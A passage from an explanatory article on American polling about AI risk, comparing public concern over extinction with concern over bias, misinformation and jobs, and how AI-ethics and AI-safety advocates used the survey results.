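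In the second wave, between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities tested how much the wording mattered. It showed the statements to 2,818 of its roughly 5,600 respondents. Half of these saw the old ethics statement, and the other half saw a version that expressed concern about bias and privacy without mentioning speculative harms. The average answers, on a scale from −3 to +3, were:

| Statement | Average agreement |
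|---|---|
| Ethical problems are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems should come before speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should accelerate | −0.3 |

Removing the comparison raised agreement by 0.4 points and moved the ethics statement from below the danger statement to above it. So the order found in 2024 depended on the comparison, and neither order is strong evidence of which harm Americans take more seriously. The change suggests that some people care about bias and privacy but don't want them put ahead of other dangers. Still, the version with the comparison scored 1.0, so people on average agreed with it too. But they may not have been dismissing extinction, because a person who thinks the danger to humanity is real might not count it among the "speculative" harms.

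Rethink Priorities also checked whether the people most exposed to biased algorithms agreed more with the ethics statement. In 2024, agreement with it was similar across racial groups. White adults were the only group who reliably agreed more with the danger statement than with the ethics statement.

### What the correlation can and can't show

In 2024, people who agreed more strongly with the danger statement also tended to agree more strongly with the ethics statement, with many exceptions. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.49, on a scale from −1 (the two sets of answers put people in opposite orders) through 0 (the orders are unrelated) to 1 (the orders are the same). In 2025, the correlation with the danger statement was higher for the ethics statement without the comparison than for the one with it.

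The correlation should have been negative if the public were divided into the same camps as the advocates. Rethink Priorities concludes that most people tend to be concerned about several risks from AI, while advocates are more likely to specialise in one kind and sometimes belittle the other. Hoes and Gilardi found that their respondents' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups in a factor analysis, a method that sorts questions by how closely the answers move together. The two findings are compatible because people can tell the two kinds of risk apart and still tend to be concerned about both.

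The correlation can't rule out distraction, though, because it compares different people at one time, and distraction is a change within the same people. Suppose three people score 0, 1 and 2 for concern about extinction, and 1, 2 and 3 for concern about bias. After they read a series of alarming articles, their extinction scores rise to 1, 2 and 3, and their bias scores fall to 0, 1 and 2. All three have been distracted, yet the correlation is 1 both before and after.

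A positive correlation can also arise when people haven't thought about either harm in particular. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which makes answers to unrelated statements correlate. That habit can't explain the whole pattern here, because it would also have made agreement with acceleration rise with the other two. Instead, acceleration correlated negatively with both danger (−0.34) and ethics (−0.18). General unease about AI fits these figures better, since an uneasy person would accept any statement that AI is harmful and reject a call to speed it up. Rethink Priorities gives a similar explanation. The survey can't show whether respondents had considered the two harms separately or disliked AI in general.

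### Daily worry since 2023

Both waves of Pulse repeated the question about daily worry from the 2023 polls. The share of adults who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April 2023 to 60% in 2024 and 56% in 2025, while the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 27% and then 29%.

Rethink Priorities estimates that a randomly chosen adult from 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023 59% of the time, counting ties as half (a measure called the "probability of superiority"). No change would give 50%. Between the 2024 and 2025 waves the figure was only 51%, so nearly all of the rise came before the autumn of 2024. Part of the rise may reflect a different pool of volunteers, because the researchers moved from Prolific to CloudResearch's panels between the 2023 polls and the first wave of Pulse.

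Jamie E and David_Moss did not investigate why worry had grown. In a comment under the 2024 results, Moss recalled that people who agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 had given various reasons. Some mentioned warnings from technology experts, some had seen *Terminator*, and some thought AI was learning faster than people could handle. Moss also said that the team had originally wanted to run Pulse every month to follow the effects of particular events, but had cut back because of changes in funding. With monthly results on both outlooks, the team could have checked whether concern about ethics dipped when extinction was in the news.

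Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for late 2025, partly to find out whether worry was levelling off, but does not appear to have published one. Other surveys suggest that it may have levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. Meanwhile, use of AI kept growing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had tried a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

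Total concern could stay steady while people shift their worry from one harm to another. YouGov's repeated questions about specific harms show little sign of such a shift between 2023 and 2026. The pollsters differ on jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports growing worry about job loss, while YouGov found no increase. But YouGov first asked about the near-term harms in August 2023, after the pause letter and the CAIS statement, so its figures can't show whether the two documents had already drawn concern away from these harms.

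## How AI-ethics and AI-safety advocates used the polling

Neither AI-ethics nor AI-safety advocates are known to have credited Rethink Priorities with finding that Americans worry more about misinformation than about extinction. The best-known arguments in 2023 for prioritising near-term harms made little or no use of polls. AI-safety organisations often quoted polls, usually to show that the public supports regulation or takes the risk of extinction seriously.

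### The case for present harms

In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, list harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that companies' warnings of extinction steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and that much of the research behind the warnings is "junk science" that outsiders can't check. They also argue that language models cannot reason, a claim that the models' later progress has made outdated. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on that claim or on public opinion, and they cite no polls.

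Bender was still making the argument in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument. Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes its main points, which are that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the real issues, encourages investment in AI and weakens the case for regulating it. These claims are about how such talk affects companies and governments, and the passages Price quotes don't mention public opinion.

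*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the CAIS statement, makes a stronger version of the argument. It holds that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. The pandemic was not yet over, and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. The article argues that the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres if they thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This version requires only that extinction be less pressing than harms people already suffer, not that it be impossible. The best answer is that a distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time.

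Groups concerned with near-term harms used polls of their own. One such group, TechEquity, polled Californians, and Futurism reported that deepfakes were their top concern at 64%, followed by disinformation at 59%. The report gives no figure for extinction. TechEquity used the poll to argue that voters don't trust technology companies to govern themselves.

There is no known example of a critic citing low public concern about extinction, although Rethink Priorities had published figures they could have used, such as the 4% who thought AI the most likely cause of extinction. Some critics instead attacked the wording of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, not the public, that had produced headlines about a 5% chance of extinction. Scientific American covered that survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

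### Price's reply to *Nature*

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects that the editorial ignores a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. If a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

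A $1 million precaution against a $10 million loss is worth taking only if the loss is more than 10% likely. If the loss would be $10 billion, a probability above 0.01% is enough.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

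An obvious objection is that anyone could use this rule to block anything by describing a bad enough disaster. Price replies that experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The argument then depends on whose estimates we trust, and Hanna and Bender reject the research behind the high ones. Price thinks the burden of proof is still on them, because wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

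Even if Price is right, the rule implies only that we shouldn't ignore extinction. A regulator with ten staff couldn't use it to decide how many of them should work on extinction risk. Price recommends that the same community work on both extinction risk and near-term harms, partly because decisions about AI now may limit later choices.

### Rethink Priorities' press release

The headline of Rethink Priorities' September 2023 press release stresses majority support for regulating AI and the view that reducing AI risk is a global priority. It links the two with the word "believing", suggesting that people wanted regulation because they held that view. The polls didn't test this. The 70% who wanted regulation were polled in April, more than six weeks before the CAIS statement existed, and the 59% who agreed with the statement came from a separate sample in June. The headline also says "AI risk"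 where the statement says "extinction", so a reader could take it to include misinformation.

The rest of the release is more balanced, and includes the low daily worry and AI's low rank among likely causes of extinction.

The release contains one clear error. It states that 7.9% of those who disagreed with the CAIS statement thought AI was not yet a threat. In Rethink Priorities' full report the figure is 21.6%, or about 74 of 342 people, and 7.9% is the share whose comments combined "not yet" with "other priorities". The error makes a common objection look rare. Critics of the statement had raised the same objection about urgency in May.

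Another line in the release is correct but easy to misquote. It gives a figure of "36% of respondents" who found other priorities more important, but the introduction to the line limits this to people who disagreed with the statement. The 36% are roughly one in nine of all the people surveyed, so quoting the line without its introduction would overstate their share as more than one in three.

The full report also offers advice on communicating AI risk. It warns that comparing AI with nuclear war may provoke a backlash, but says the comparison could also make clear that the concern isn't merely about "less existential problems, such as job loss". It suggests stressing urgency, and says that public support for AI safety might grow if more people knew the arguments against common objections. AI Impacts cautioned in 2023 that Rethink Priorities, among other pollsters, "may have agendas too".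 A possible agenda is a reason to read the tables as well as the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Polls as evidence of public backing

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, was encouraged by YouGov's finding that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Its piece *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* suggests that, if the result is taken at face value, the organisation can worry less about sounding like "sci fi". The piece describes the 46% as "concerned" or "very concerned", but YouGov's categories were "somewhat" and "very" concerned, and more than half of the 46% were only somewhat concerned.

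80,000 Hours did not treat the poll as a measure of danger. It disagreed with respondents about asteroids, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of one causing human extinction is about one in a million. It also said its priorities depend partly on which problems other people neglect. On that reasoning, wide public concern could make a problem a lower priority for the organisation if the concern brought in money and staff.

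The AI Policy Institute went further, saying that Americans' "top priority" was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI and that relatively few people put harms such as job loss or bias first. This is almost the opposite of the claim about Rethink Priorities. The institute had an interest in the answer. In its 2023 launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, it set out to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to focus on extinction when much of the discussion was about jobs. The announcement is also inconsistent about the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, giving 83% in the summary and 86% in the findings.

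Two of the institute's later polls seem to support the claim, but neither supports it strongly. In September 2023, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 46% of voters preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats", 22% preferred to focus on "weaker known near term threats", and about a third chose neither. The wording also assumes that near-term harms are weaker, which AI-ethics advocates don't accept.

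The other poll followed President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's executive order* reports that 71% of respondents thought it most important to restrict AI's potentially dangerous capabilities, while 15% chose the alternative of expanding consumers' access and lowering prices. Neither option specified a danger, so the 71% could easily include people worried only about deepfakes.

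Campaigners for a halt to AI development also collect such results. PauseAI's list includes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 49% supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI and 20% opposed it, and a Sentience Institute poll in which 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow AI down. These polls are good evidence that people support the policies, but they don't show why. Someone could back a slowdown to protect jobs, for example.

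### Agreement is not priority

Voters can agree that AI might end humanity and still care more about other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't put AI in their top two. Subtraction gives the rest:

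| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction from AI was likely put AI in their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). Rounding could explain the difference. Thinking extinction likely seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

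Saying that voters "don't care" about AI goes too far, though. A voter who can pick only two issues might choose the cost of living and health care and still want strict rules for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed the following week wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A politician could conclude from the two polls that voters would welcome such a law but few would change their vote over it.

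The public gives low priority to AI issues in general, not just extinction. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that fewer than 1% of people considered AI of any kind the most important political issue. AI-ethics advocates face the same difficulty if they want to turn concern about misinformation into pressure on legislators.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls did not show in advance how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022.

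### Campaigning on jobs and children

Some AI-safety advocates have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, but their paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, led by the Seismic Foundation, advises campaigners to begin with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced.

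On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. There were three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so they saw each message about three times on average.

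This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. The simplest score is the number of times people pick a message as best, minus the number of times they pick it as worst, divided by the number of times they see it. If a message appears 100 times and gets 40 "best" picks and 15 "worst" picks, it scores 0.25. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

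Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, and children also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. The abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the results section says it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Mental health, which the paper recommends as a campaign subject, also did poorly. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message can greatly lower the average, and this may also have happened with existential risk.

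The scores are also relative, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to act, or none would. Respondents only judged the messages, and the test didn't measure whether people signed petitions or called their representatives. It can help a campaigner choose among these messages, but it can't show that a campaign about extinction would fail.

It also doesn't show that people worry less about losing control of AI than about losing jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control. In their own five-country survey of roughly 10,000 people, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. If the levels of concern are so similar, the messages' different scores probably reflect how they connect with people's lives.

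The psychological explanation is less certain. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines warning of extinction raised the perceived risk, which we might not expect if people simply rejected reminders of death. People may accept a warning without acting on it.

The strategy also depends on whether laws against near-term harms would help prevent catastrophic ones. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, for example, legislators might require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could help catch more dangerous failures. But they might only set age limits for chatbots. The paper acknowledges this and says campaigners would have to push deliberately for the broader measures.

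### Whether the two causes compete

Others in the AI-safety camp also think that work on one kind of harm helps with the other. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues more broadly that concerns about AI mostly complement each other, and that measures to reduce one danger usually help with the other or leave it unaffected. Mowshowitz allows for exceptions, such as when a budget is fixed or when a quick fix for today's systems wouldn't work on more powerful ones.

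Mowshowitz was responding to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Emma Hoes had said on social media that they showed people "consistently prioritize" threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss over "sci-fi doom". Her statement resembles the claim about Rethink Priorities but describes a different study. Mowshowitz welcomed the finding that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about near-term harms, but pointed out that respondents had rated extinction as less likely, which is different from giving it lower priority.

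The experiments also prompted one critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, to concede that the distraction argument had been a mistake. He said the two camps had often benefited from each other's policy work, even while refusing to cooperate. Biden's executive order is an example, since it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement at a time when extinction was prominent in the news. Funding didn't stop immediately either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute where Hanna works. But grants take months to arrange, so this one is little evidence of the longer-term effect. And at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

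Mowshowitz's own account of US politics is in tension with the idea that the two causes are complements. He complains that hostility to "AI ethics" within the Trump administration has made officials suspicious of the word "safety" and less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. If he is right, the two causes can hinder each other politically even when their policy goals are compatible.

### What public concern can settle

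If Americans do worry more about misinformation than extinction, that is some reason for policy to deal with misinformation first. Elected officials should answer to the people they govern, and people know a good deal about harms they have experienced. Someone who has lost work to AI may understand the damage better than a forecaster does.

How much people worry about a risk doesn't show what the government can usefully do about it. The government may have a cheap remedy for a less common worry and no good remedy for a widespread one. People also treat worry and policy as separate questions. In April 2023, most of Rethink Priorities' respondents hardly worried about AI from day to day, yet about half supported a pause.

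It is better to ask directly which AI harms should take priority, but how the harms are described can determine the answer. The AI Policy Institute contrasted "powerful unknown threats" with "weaker" near-term ones, and voters preferred, by two to one, to focus on the powerful ones. When Rethink Priorities contrasted ethical problems with "speculative" harms in its Pulse surveys, respondents tended to agree that the ethical problems should get more attention. A fairer question would name specific harms, avoid calling any of them weak or speculative, and ask how to divide a fixed budget among them.

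Public opinion is weakest as evidence of how large the risk of extinction is. The median estimate was 1% in Public First's poll and 15% in Rethink Priorities', but the answer options can't have changed the actual risk. AI-safety advocates therefore can't use the 15% to show that the risk is high, and AI-ethics advocates can't use low daily worry to show that it is negligible. Applying Price's rule requires a probability from people with relevant expertise, and experts on AI disagree widely about it.
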